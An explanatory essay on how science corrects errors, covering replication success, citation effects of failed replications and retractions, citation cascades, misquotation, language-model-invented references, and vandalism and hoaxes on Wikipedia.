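Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of success to these papers, and the share that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To see why the shares differ, suppose an original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25 and a replication has 545 participants, the median in SCORE. The table shows whether each of three possible results would count as a success under three of the definitions.

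| Definition of success | Replication finds 0.05 | Replication finds 0.12 | Replication finds 0.20 | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined show a significant effect | pass | pass | pass | 74.8% |
| The replication alone shows a significant effect in the same direction | fail | pass | pass | 49.3% |
| The original result lies within the replication's margin of error | fail | fail | pass | 28.6% |

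The first definition allows a strong original result to outweigh a weak replication, which makes sense only if journals did not select the original for being positive. Under the third, a replication that clearly finds an effect counts as a failure if the effect is smaller than the original.

Even under a single definition, a true claim can fail by chance. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with 545 people will miss it about 35% of the time. If such a claim had a 50% chance of being true before the replication, it would still have a 27% chance after one failure. The same replication would almost never miss a correlation of 0.25. A failure is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the original study reported, but much weaker evidence that there is no effect.

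López-Nicolás and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested the usual definitions of replication success using numbers modelled on the SCORE data. They found the definitions unreliable at typical sample sizes, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information. They then combined each original with its replication, using methods that correct for likely exaggeration in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, they ruled out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. More of the claims may therefore reflect real effects than the 55.1% success rate suggests, even though the original papers typically overstated the size of those effects.

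A replication can also fail because it differs from the original in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama in its materials. Researchers repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. They have to judge which features of the original were essential, and they may be wrong. A successful replication doesn't prove the original claim, since both studies may share a faulty measure.

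Nobody knows what the replication rate ought to be. A field could push it close to 100% by testing only what it already understood. In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, Rubin (2026) instead compares the observed rate with the rate people expect. Across six forecasting studies, people predicted on average that about 63% of findings would replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin suggests that part of the remedy is to lower expectations. That would make readers more cautious about published findings in general, but to know which ones to drop, they need to hear whether the particular claims they use have replicated.

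### Whether failure reduces citations

Researchers usually measure how much a claim is used by counting citations to the paper that made it. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) counted citations to 80 papers from three earlier replication projects. The projects covered psychology, where 39% of findings replicated, economics, where 61% did, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*, where 62% did. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated. When later papers cited the failed ones, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure.

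Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's finding that unreliable papers attract more citations may not hold generally. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, report that citations do not predict replicability in psychology. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also mention a pooled analysis without statistical adjustments in which papers with weaker replication results had slightly fewer citations.

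The change in the citation gap after a failed replication is better evidence about self-correction than the gap itself. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy estimated that the gap between the failed papers and the others narrowed by about 1.2 citations a year, with a margin of error from a widening of 0.6 to a narrowing of about 3. Their data therefore rule out a collapse in citations to the failed papers relative to the others, but not a modest loss.

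*Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) tracked citations of 98 psychology articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations of the original articles by 5% to 9% on average compared with successful ones, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the original studies also cited the replication.

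In economics, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) started with 204 replicated studies, of which 111 had failed according to the replicators. Coupé and Reed matched replicated papers with unreplicated ones that had nearly the same number of citations in each year before the replication. They found no sign, over three years or five, that failed papers fell further behind their matches in citations than papers with successful or mixed replications did. In their preferred analysis, the estimated effect of a failure ranged from a loss of 0.4 citations a year to a gain of 1.7.

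Prominent criticism also seems to have little effect on how often a paper is cited. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, examined 56 comments that the *American Economic Review* published between 2010 and 2020 on its own earlier papers. The comments received an average of seven citations a year, while the papers they criticised received 74. Even in that journal and two others run by the same association, only 41 of 205 references to the papers were accompanied by a reference to the comment. Ankel-Peters and colleagues saw no effect on the papers' citations, even when the comment raised substantial problems.

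The clearest sign that citations decline after a failed replication comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023). They collected 228 psychology papers that had all failed to replicate. They used these papers' citations from before each failure to estimate how many a paper of a given age and publication year would normally receive, then measured how far the later counts fell short. Over the first 14 years after publication, failure was associated with an estimated average decline of 14%, from about 24 citations a year to about 21. The shortfall grew with time, so this average understates the drop for papers whose failures had been public longest.

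### Why the estimates differ

In psychology, the estimates are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Von Hippel estimated a drop of 5% to 9%, and Clark and colleagues estimated 14%. Both drops are modest, and the main difference is that only Clark and colleagues had a large enough sample to distinguish the drop from chance. They calculated that they needed about 100 papers that had failed to replicate for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop, while von Hippel had 98 papers in total, including those that had replicated.

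Timing also matters if the effect builds slowly, because a paper published a year after a failed replication may have been finished before the replication came out. In a 2021 version of their paper, Coupé and Reed pointed out that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only one year of data after some of the replications. Clark and colleagues had an average of about five years per paper.

The studies also differ in what they compare failed papers with. Coupé and Reed found that replicated papers gained between 0.5 and 2 citations a year over similar papers that nobody had replicated. Publicity may explain part of this gain, since readers can discover a paper through a published critique of it. Publicity would partly hide the harm from a failed replication if researchers compare a paper's citations with its own earlier citations, but much less if they compare them with those of papers that replicated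 successfully.

Other features of Clark and colleagues' design could exaggerate the harm. Most of the failures they studied came after 2012, when psychologists were growing sceptical of small studies, so citations to such papers might have fallen anyway. The average paper was about ten years old when it failed, so the expected counts for older papers depend on the minority that had not yet failed by that age. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other criticism and related research may explain some of the decline.

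The evidence from economics does not rule out a drop in citations of similar size. Close matches are hard to find for heavily cited papers, so Coupé and Reed's main comparisons used between 74 and 142 of their 204 papers and gave most weight to rarely cited ones. Ankel-Peters and colleagues studied famous papers but looked for a drop by eye, and they could easily have missed a fall from 74 citations a year to 64 among ordinary fluctuations.

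Better data may settle some of this. FLoRA, a library of replications run by the research network FORRT, contains over 2,100 pairs of original studies and replications. In a May 2026 talk, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, Josefina Weinerova presented preliminary results from an analysis with Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler, which uses the library to compare citations to studies that failed to replicate with citations to matched controls. FORRT's *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer*, updated weekly, tracks how often later papers cite an original together with one of its replications. The library is much larger than earlier samples, but Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) concede in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that it is neither comprehensive nor representative. Researchers don't choose at random what to replicate, and the library mostly includes studies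 that describe themselves as replications.

### What a citation count cannot show

A paper can be cited as often as before while opinion turns against it, if critics replace supporters. It can also be cited less because its topic has gone out of fashion. Citation counts also leave out people who learn of the claim from a lecture, a textbook or a Wikipedia article.

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, therefore read the citing passages. They chose four well-known findings in psychology:

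- using self-control on one task weakens it on the next ("ego depletion");
- making people's faces smile makes cartoons seem funnier;
- reminders of money make people more favourable to free markets;
- seeing an American flag moves people toward Republican views.

Many laboratories had jointly repeated each study with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original, and every replication found an effect close to zero.

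For the smiling study, the share of favourable citations fell from 88% in the year before the replication to 78% afterwards, and the unfavourable share rose from zero to 7%. For the classic 1998 paper on ego depletion, the favourable share fell from 79% to 77%, and yearly citations rose from 191 in 2015 to 199 in 2019.

Most of the articles that cited these two papers never mentioned the replication. The share that did stayed near 20% for ego depletion but rose from 13% to 41% in three years for the smiling study. Among articles that cited the replication, 56% cited the ego depletion paper favourably and 64% the smiling study, compared with 77% and 78% of all later citing articles. Learning of the failure may have changed some minds, but people who already had doubts were probably also more likely to look for the replication and cite it.

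Hardwicke and colleagues describe another study in which researchers showed psychologists replication results directly. The psychologists often revised their stated beliefs, but only modestly. This suggests that many citations remain favourable because the people citing the paper have not seen the correction, and that seeing it would not change every mind.

A failed replication doesn't prove a claim false, so some continued support is reasonable, but supporters who know of the failure can be expected to explain why the claim survives it. Of the 60 articles that cited both the original study and the failed replication and still favoured the original, only about half gave such an explanation. Across all the articles that cited both studies, Hardwicke and colleagues found 58 arguments, 45 of which appealed to differences in method or to other conditions that might have hidden the effect. Only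 three of the articles containing such arguments had an author from the original study, so the defence did not come only from people protecting their own work.

Replicators and original authors often disagree even when they have the same information. Ankel-Peters and colleagues surveyed economists whose papers had been criticised and those who wrote the critical comments, and often found no consensus on whether the original contribution still stood. A paper's citation count may therefore hold steady in some cases because researchers don't know about the criticism, and in others because the dispute is unresolved.

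### Failures that experts could predict

Some of the errors may have been detectable without a replication. Before each of the three projects that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied reported its results, researchers in the field could bet on which findings would replicate. In these prediction markets, traders buy and sell a contract that pays out only if a finding replicates, so its price serves as the group's estimate of the chance that it will. The prices predicted the outcomes well, even after Serra-Garcia and Gneezy allowed for the statistical power of the original studies, so the traders were doing more than betting against studies with small samples.

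This fits Rubin's finding that forecasters are too optimistic. People can be right about which findings are weakest and still overestimate how many will replicate. The papers they trusted least had more citations on average.

Reviewers and editors come from the same community as the traders, yet they had approved these papers. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept less reliable evidence when a result is more interesting, but say their data cannot establish this. The traders may also have done better because a market combines many people's judgments, whereas a journal typically asks a few reviewers. They also placed their bets years after publication, when some may have heard of unpublished failed replications.

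Authors sometimes know that their own findings are weak. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (2021) collects 13 statements in which psychology researchers explain how they lost confidence in one of their own published findings. A survey across disciplines found that such doubts were surprisingly common but rarely became public.

In these cases somebody already doubts the claim, and the obstacle is making the doubt public, which brings little reward. Comments made up more than 10% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* in the 1980s but only 2% to 3% in recent years. Orley Ashenfelter, a former editor, told Ankel-Peters and colleagues that he believed comments did not earn the same "points" as other publications in tenure decisions.

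The third step would remain even if doubts were public. FORRT is therefore building tools that show known replications where researchers search for papers and manage their references, as its *Making Replications Count* describes.

### A correction in chemistry

In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel contrasts psychology's record with an episode from early twentieth-century chemistry. In 1898 the physicist William Crookes warned that the world would run short of food unless chemists learned to make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Two years later Wilhelm Ostwald, one of Germany's leading chemists, announced that he had made ammonia, the key ingredient. He applied for a patent and offered the process to the chemical company BASF for a million marks.

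BASF had a junior chemist, Carl Bosch, repeat the experiment, and he got at most a few drops of ammonia before the reaction stopped. Bosch eventually found that some of the iron Ostwald had used to speed up the reaction contained a little iron nitride. The nitrogen in the ammonia came from this impurity and not from the air, so the process could never yield more than a trace. BASF declined to buy the process. Ostwald complained that the company had relied on an "inexperienced, know-nothing chemist", but when BASF brought him in, he couldn't make it work either, and he withdrew the patent application. About nine years after Ostwald's announcement, Fritz Haber solved the problem. Bosch repeated Haber's experiment successfully, and BASF opened an ammonia factory in 1913.

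Von Hippel gives two reasons why this correction succeeded. First, BASF could sell fertiliser only if the process worked, however great Ostwald's reputation. Second, chemists could specify the temperature, pressure and catalyst exactly, so if another laboratory got a different result under the same conditions, somebody had made a mistake. Defenders of ego depletion, by contrast, could always point to some difference between the original experiment and its replication. Ostwald tried a similar defence by blaming Bosch's inexperience, but BASF could test it by asking Ostwald to run the process himself.

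The correction also reached its user more directly, because BASF both detected the error and would have used the claim. Bosch's result didn't have to get past a journal or reach thousands of scattered readers. By contrast, an article that cites a failed psychology study can succeed even if the study's claim is false, and its authors may never find out.

These explanations rest on a few episodes that von Hippel chose, including cold fusion. In 1989, two chemists claimed to have achieved nuclear fusion in a simple laboratory device, and other laboratories failed to reproduce it within six months. Scientists have told von Hippel that unreliable results survive in parts of the natural sciences where only one laboratory has the equipment and few others care. Unreliable claims can also survive when they have practical importance. Hardwicke and colleagues cite earlier work showing that medical claims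 from observational studies kept receiving favourable citations after randomised trials had strongly contradicted them. Patients recover or decline for many reasons, so a doctor who acts on such a claim gets a much less clear answer than Bosch did.

Chemists, too, could rely on a wrong number for years when using it didn't immediately expose the error. After the First World War, Haber set out to extract gold from seawater to help pay Germany's reparations. He relied on published estimates, including one from 1878 of 65 micrograms of gold per litre, and spent years developing methods that would be profitable at that concentration. His backers fitted out a laboratory on an ocean liner. In 1923 he measured the gold at sea and found less than a ten-thousandth of what he had expected.

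## How citations turn weak claims into accepted facts

Researchers who rely on a published claim, as Haber did with the figures for gold, usually cite a paper for it, and readers take the citation as a sign that somebody has tested the claim. But in a citation cascade, papers can cite one another for years without adding evidence, and the claim still gains authority. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) maps one such cascade in detail.

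### A protein in diseased muscle

Inclusion body myositis is a disease that weakens the muscles. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles presented this as likely or established.

Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements on whether beta amyloid and two related molecules are abnormally present in these patients' muscle fibres. He found 242 papers that discussed the molecules, linked by 675 citations. He classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical, and each paper as a report of experiments on patients' muscle, an animal or cell study, a review, or something else. A colleague checked his work on 17% of the papers.

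Four of the papers with patient data strongly supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. None of the four measured how many fibres were affected, and their tests could not clearly distinguish beta amyloid from the larger protein it comes from.

Six other papers with patient data weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers, from the laboratory that had written the supportive ones, reported that two of the molecules also appear in muscle regenerating from other diseases.

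The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the six contrary ones received about two each. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The laboratory behind the supportive papers was selective even with its own work. It never again cited one of its own contrary papers, although it cited other experimental papers on beta amyloid 104 times.

Greenberg uses "amplification" for the spread of a claim through papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. Supportive citation paths, which are chains of references from paper to paper, grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The growth in paths exaggerates the growth in support, because each new paper adds a path for every chain behind the papers it cites. But the paths do show where the references would have led readers,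 and 95% of them ran through four review articles by a single research group.

His third distortion, invention, means creating support that the cited papers don't provide. One paper stated as fact that beta amyloid appears before other muscle damage, but the paper it cited only suggested that beta amyloid "may represent early changes". Nine of the 37 citations for this idea about timing led to papers that didn't discuss it. Seven papers cited short abstracts as if they were full papers. Three others cited a study as confirming the main claim, although that study found no beta amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

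Greenberg tested how much citation bias mattered by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also came with citations to the contrary data available at the time. In that network, five of the six neglected papers ranked among the authorities, based on the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages.

In the simplest cascade models, one public piece of contrary evidence can change people's choices. Here six published papers did not, and Greenberg suggests that many authors may never have known of them because no review article mentioned the contrary data. Authors also had a reason to repeat the claim, because funders want a strong hypothesis based on the current literature. Of the nine successful grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released to Greenberg, eight contained citation bias or invention.

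Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did no experiments to test whether it is true. He also chose a single claim in his own specialty, so his study can't establish how common such networks are. Researchers still disagreed about the order of events in the disease in 2015, when Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues argued in *Amyloid deposits and inflammatory infiltrates in sporadic inclusion body myositis* that inflammation comes before degeneration.

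### Ten papers and one experiment

A literature like this can look stronger than it is. In an invented example, ten papers state that a certain protein damages muscle.

| Paper | New data on the claim | What it cites for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A | one experiment | nothing |
| B, a review | none | A |
| C, a review | none | A and B |
| D to J, seven later papers | none | B and C |

Only two of the ten papers' 17 citations for the claim point to the experiment. Someone who starts from paper D finds two reviews that agree with each other.

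Suppose a positive experiment multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, as in the earlier example of publication bias. A reader who mistakes the ten papers for ten independent experiments multiplies the odds by 16 ten times, a factor of about a trillion, when the correct factor is still 16.

Suppose another laboratory repeats the experiment with the same tests and finds nothing. This lowers the factor from 16 to 3.4. If neither review mentions the failure, D to J will cite no paper that reports it, but one sentence about it in review C would reach all seven.

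### Misquoted sources and copied misprints

The example assumes each paper repeats the claim accurately. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies that compared statements in medical texts with their cited sources. Of about 32,000 statements, an estimated 16.9% misquoted the source and 8.0% did so seriously, usually because the source didn't support the statement at all. In one serious case, authors made a firm claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. In a minor case, "42 abscesses in 40 patients" became 42 patients.

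The rate varied widely between studies, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find a rate between 5% and 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Their earlier estimate, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), was 25.4%, but the newer one is lower because they changed how they count quotations. The new method gives 17.0% for the studies in the earlier analysis.

Small risks of error add up when authors cite papers that cite other papers. If each retelling had an independent 8% chance of a serious error, a claim retold by five papers in turn would have a 34% chance of picking up at least one.

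Repeated misprints suggest that authors often copy citations from other papers' reference lists, and may not have read the papers they cite. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined the 4,300 citations of one famous paper and found 196 misprints, but only 45 different ones. Thousands of misprints are possible, so two people would rarely make the same one by chance. About 151 of the 196 authors had therefore probably copied the reference from somebody else's list. If those authors had not read the paper and the other 45 had, then 23% of the 196 had read it. Some of the 45 may not have read it either, and Simkin and Roychowdhury's corrected estimate of the share of readers is about 20%.

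A copied reference is weak evidence that someone didn't read the paper, because they can read it carefully and then copy the reference to save typing. *An introduction to the theory of citing* acknowledges that the first report provoked a debate on this point. Identical errors also may not come from other authors' reference lists. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, found 16 conference papers that cited a real machine-learning paper under the same wrong title. The "cite" button on the website OpenReview returned that title and may be the source.

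Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers, and 39 of the 94 respondents admitted pasting in references without checking them. Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 said they had cited unread papers that the tools suggested. People may underreport such habits, but the answers support treating copying and not reading as separate problems. Misprints are good evidence of copying but a poor measure of how often people cite papers they haven't read.

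### What retraction changes

Authors who copy references may also cite a paper that has since been retracted. Retraction is the strongest correction signal in science, because the journal itself withdraws the paper. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* reviews studies that compare retracted papers with similar unretracted ones.

Furman, Jensen and Murray compared retracted biomedical papers with those printed immediately before and after them in the same journal. Within a year of retraction, the retracted papers were getting 45% as many citations as their neighbours, and this later fell to 20%. A paper that would normally receive ten citations a year would end up with two. In psychology, Clark and colleagues estimated that citations decline by 14% after a failed replication, which would leave the same paper with between eight and nine.

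Papers that still cite a retracted paper seldom mention the retraction. Nair, writing for the publishing-services company Enago, cites a large 2021 study of biomedical papers in which only about 5% of later citations acknowledged the retraction. That figure leaves out any researchers who stopped citing a paper because they learned it had been retracted, so it doesn't show that 95% of researchers ignore retractions. Furman and colleagues read the later citations of 20 retracted papers and found that most came from researchers who either seemed aware of the retraction or didn't build on the paper's findings.

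Retracting a paper can also reduce citations to its authors' other work. Lu and colleagues found that when someone else had reported the problem, the authors' earlier papers lost about 10% of their citations within a few years. The team detected no loss when the authors had reported it themselves, as happened in about 22% of retractions. In a later study by the same team, coauthors with less standing lost citations to their other work, while those in the top 10% by standing lost hardly any. Readers may have used reputation to guess who was at fault.

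Azoulay and colleagues found that after a paper was retracted, papers on similar topics by unconnected authors also lost citations, especially when the retraction cast doubt on the findings. Some of this caution is reasonable because related papers may share a faulty method or assumption, but it can also harm sound work.

A retraction is a strong signal that a paper is unreliable, but journals in biology and medicine retract only about 1.4 papers in 10,000, mostly within two years of publication. Replications tend to come later, when other researchers may already have built on the claim.

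### Single genes for depression

A line of research can be wrong without giving journals a reason to retract its papers. In 1996 researchers linked a variant of a gene that helps transport the brain chemical serotonin to anxiety-related traits. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues, who had followed 847 New Zealanders, reported that stressful events raised the risk of depression more in people with one version of this gene. Hundreds of studies of this and other "candidate genes" followed.

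Doubts were public by 2009, when a pooled analysis of 14 studies with 14,250 participants found no sign that the serotonin gene changed the effect of stress. Two years later, a pooled analysis of 54 studies reached the opposite conclusion. Pooled analyses could not settle the question because they depended on what researchers had published. In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller counted how often psychiatric studies found that a gene and an environment acted together. They found that 96% of first reports were positive, compared with 27% of replication attempts.

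Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 candidate genes for depression, each the subject of at least ten earlier studies. They fixed their analyses in advance and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes.

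This test came 23 years after the first report on the serotonin gene and ten years after the first large negative analysis. It became possible once researchers could afford to measure the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people. Whole-genome scans showed that common variants linked to depression typically change the odds by only a few percent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a common variant that raises the odds by 3%, a study needs roughly 37,000 people with depression and as many without it. A study of 847 people had almost no chance of finding such an effect, so a positive result was much more likely to be a fluke or an exaggeration.

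The new data also provided an external check, because the scans covered the whole genome regardless of which genes researchers thought mattered. Many geneticists had given up on candidate genes well before 2019, but other researchers kept publishing studies of them.

### References to papers that don't exist

The candidate-gene papers reported real experiments, but a growing number of citations now point to papers that don't exist. A language model that supplies references without looking them up can combine real authors, a real journal and a plausible title into a fake citation. The problem is older than language models. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* quotes F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who warned that cited sources were "occasionally even imaginary".

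In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers against four large databases. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Human reviewers checked a sample of the references that the study's system had classified as invented and agreed with the classification 91% of the time.

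In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint collections and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. Searches always miss some real sources, so they counted only the missing titles in excess of the share found before language models came into wide use. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, extending the trend from August to the end of the year.

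Zhao and colleagues estimate far more invented references in PubMed Central than Topaz and colleagues do. Zhao and colleagues put the excess at 0.27% of references in August 2025, which is about 14 invented references per 100 papers at about 51 references per paper. Topaz and colleagues found about one per 200 papers in late 2025, but they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented reference may well lack. Zhao and colleagues' figure could include some real but obscure sources if authors have begun to cite more of them. The increase in invented references is therefore more certain than how common they are.

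Language models are probably a major cause of the rise in invented references. Zhao and colleagues found more of these references in papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI use, and the steepest rise began in mid-2024. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) lists two other possible contributors: companies that sell fraudulent manuscripts and changes in which journals the archive includes.

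Peer review catches few of these invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented ones remained in the published versions. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely invented references in about 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and at USENIX Security. Its count included real titles with badly wrong author lists. Xu and colleagues, who looked only at titles and checked each suspicious one by hand, found invalid references in 1.6% of 2025 papers at eight conferences, up from an average of 0.9% from 2020 to 2024.

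Correction after publication is slow and uncommon. Li and Mei (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose Fault?"), describe a commentary that *PNAS* published in September 2025 and retracted about nine months later. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and hadn't checked the results. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that journals had not corrected 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged.

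Invented references can also acquire citations of their own. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, the education researcher Ben Williamson (2026) describes receiving, as a journal editor, a manuscript that cited a 2021 article under his name that he had never written. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) examines an invented article attributed to Williamson and a colleague, which had 43 citations on Google Scholar at the time. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create a placeholder record, which collects citations like the record of a real paper. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article, and it answered that the article existed, pointing to a journal page that had cited it. A citation of the false reference had become evidence that the article was real. The same can happen when a newspaper copies an error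 from an encyclopedia and the encyclopedia later cites the newspaper to support it.

Human error may have created the phantom article, since some of the papers citing it are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay notes that the citing papers come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong. Some of the 43 citations may also have come separately from AI models rather than from authors copying one another. An analysis summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* found that hallucinated references are predictable combinations of real names, journals and keywords, so a model may give the same one to several people. But Zhao and colleagues found that the pattern extends beyond this case. Since 2024, a rapidly growing share of references has matched no real publication yet already appeared on Google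 Scholar as a work that other papers cite.

Even at 0.27% of references, invented sources are about a thirtieth as common as the serious misquotations that Baethge and Jergas measured. They are also easier to find, because a title search will usually show that a paper doesn't exist, while someone has to read the cited paper to find a misquotation.

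## How errors live and die on Wikipedia

A scientific correction has to reach people who already have the original paper, but when a Wikipedia editor replaces a false sentence, everyone who opens the article afterwards sees the new version. Volunteers write the encyclopedia in about 300 languages, and almost anyone can change almost any article. Edits usually appear immediately, before other editors review them.

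Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of an article in a public page history, which records the time and author of each change. An editor who spots damage can restore an earlier version, or "revert" the article, in a click or two, so removing a falsehood usually takes less time than writing it. Editors find damage through a public feed of recent changes and through watchlists, which show changes to articles they follow. Automated editing programs called bots revert the crudest vandalism.

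Subtler problems need judgement. Under the sourcing rules, readers must be able to trace a claim to a reliable published source, and editors may not add their own research. Each article has a talk page where editors argue about what it should contain. Editors also choose administrators, who can lock an article or block an account.

When an editor fixes a mistake on Wikipedia, later readers see the corrected text without having to find or apply the correction themselves. But somebody has to notice the error first, and the fix doesn't reach people who read or copied the old version.

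### How many readers see the damage

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, estimated how many people see damage before someone repairs it. They examined 58 million edits to English Wikipedia from 2002 to 2006 and counted a version of an article as damaged if somebody later reverted it with a comment about vandalism or with an anti-vandalism tool. They found about 2.1 million cases of damage this way and used traffic data to estimate how often people had viewed the damaged versions.

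| Estimated views before repair | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| No more than 1 | 42% |
| More than 100 | 11% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.75% |
| More than 10,000 | 0.06% |

Overall, about one view in 270 was of a damaged article, and the rate rose to one in 150 by October 2006. About 70% of cases of damage ended within ten views, but the average case received about 90. The 11% that lasted beyond 100 views must therefore account for roughly three quarters or more of all views of damaged articles.

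Editors did not always repair popular articles quickly. In January 2006 somebody deleted all the text of the article "Message", and it received about 120,000 views in the 35 hours before anyone restored it. Possibly none of those viewers were editors. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people viewed an article and how often they edited it.

Partial repairs can also hide damage. A vandal replaced the introduction to an article about the actor Daniel Baldwin with false claims. Someone removed the false text the next day but didn't restore the original, so the article had no proper introduction for about three months.

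Three judges classified 308 cases of damage. They labelled 53% as nonsense, 28% as offensive and 20% as misinformation, such as a changed date or an inserted "not". Misinformation was harder to recognise than nonsense. Of the cases that at least two judges labelled as misinformation, all three agreed on only 45%, compared with 66% for nonsense. The study counted only damage that somebody eventually found and reverted, so it shows how quickly editors fix the errors they notice but not how many they miss.

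Priedhorsky and colleagues thought that bots had halted the growth in views of damaged articles in 2006. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) provided a better test of how much bots matter by studying four outages of ClueBot NG, one of the most active anti-vandalism bots, in the first half of 2011. Each outage lasted days or weeks. The average time to revert an edit almost doubled during the outages. Editors and other tools reverted a smaller share of edits at first but later caught up.

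In the simple model of imitation and correction described earlier, the outages correspond to roughly halving the correction rate. More readers saw vandalism while the bot was down, but it was still removed eventually, because hardly anyone imitates vandalism and even a low rate of correction eliminates an error that isn't imitated. In 2021 a contributor signing as WSC wrote on a Wikimedia mailing list that dealing with vandalism was mostly automated and that spam was now the bigger worry.

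### Hoaxes that survive the first inspection

Hoax articles describe people, things or events that never existed, and some look like ordinary articles. In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) examined more than 20,000 hoaxes that editors had identified on English Wikipedia and found that most had little impact.

Volunteers called patrollers inspect new articles soon after they are created. Editors flagged about 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of this inspection, 92% within a day, 94% within a week, 96% within a month and 99% within a year. Detection slowed sharply after the first hour, and a hoax that survived that hour had about a 40% chance of lasting a month and a 10% chance of lasting a year. These figures leave out any hoaxes that nobody has found.

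A few of the surviving hoaxes had many readers. SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*, a public dataset from the same study, contains 64 that passed a patroller's inspection, lasted at least a month and received at least 100 views a day, or at least about 3,000 views each.

Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one a hoax and one genuine. People picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A computer program was right 86% of the time. People tended to trust long articles with plenty of formatting, which a hoaxer can easily supply. The program also used evidence outside the text, such as whether other Wikipedia articles had mentioned the subject before and how experienced the article's creator was.

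### When the published sources are wrong

Checking an article against its sources can't reveal errors in the sources. The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse described an example in *The "Undue Weight" of Truth on Wikipedia* (2012). After a bombing in Chicago's Haymarket Square in 1886, a court convicted eight anarchists. Wikipedia's article stated that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting any of them to the bombing. Messer-Kruse had studied the trial records, which showed six weeks of proceedings and more than 100 witnesses, and tried to correct the article.

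Other editors reverted the historian Timothy Messer-Kruse's changes to Wikipedia's Haymarket article. They objected that he relied on court records, when Wikipedia prefers sources that interpret such documents, and that most published histories agreed with the article. When his book on the trial appeared, they still treated it as a minority view, and Wikipedia tells editors to give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. The article changed only after he wrote an essay that drew attention to the dispute.

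Wikipedia has good reasons to follow the majority of sources. Its editors are mostly anonymous, few are experts, and many people who say they have overturned the accepted history are wrong. But following the majority is a form of imitation, so Wikipedia will usually repeat an error that most historians share until enough of them change their minds.

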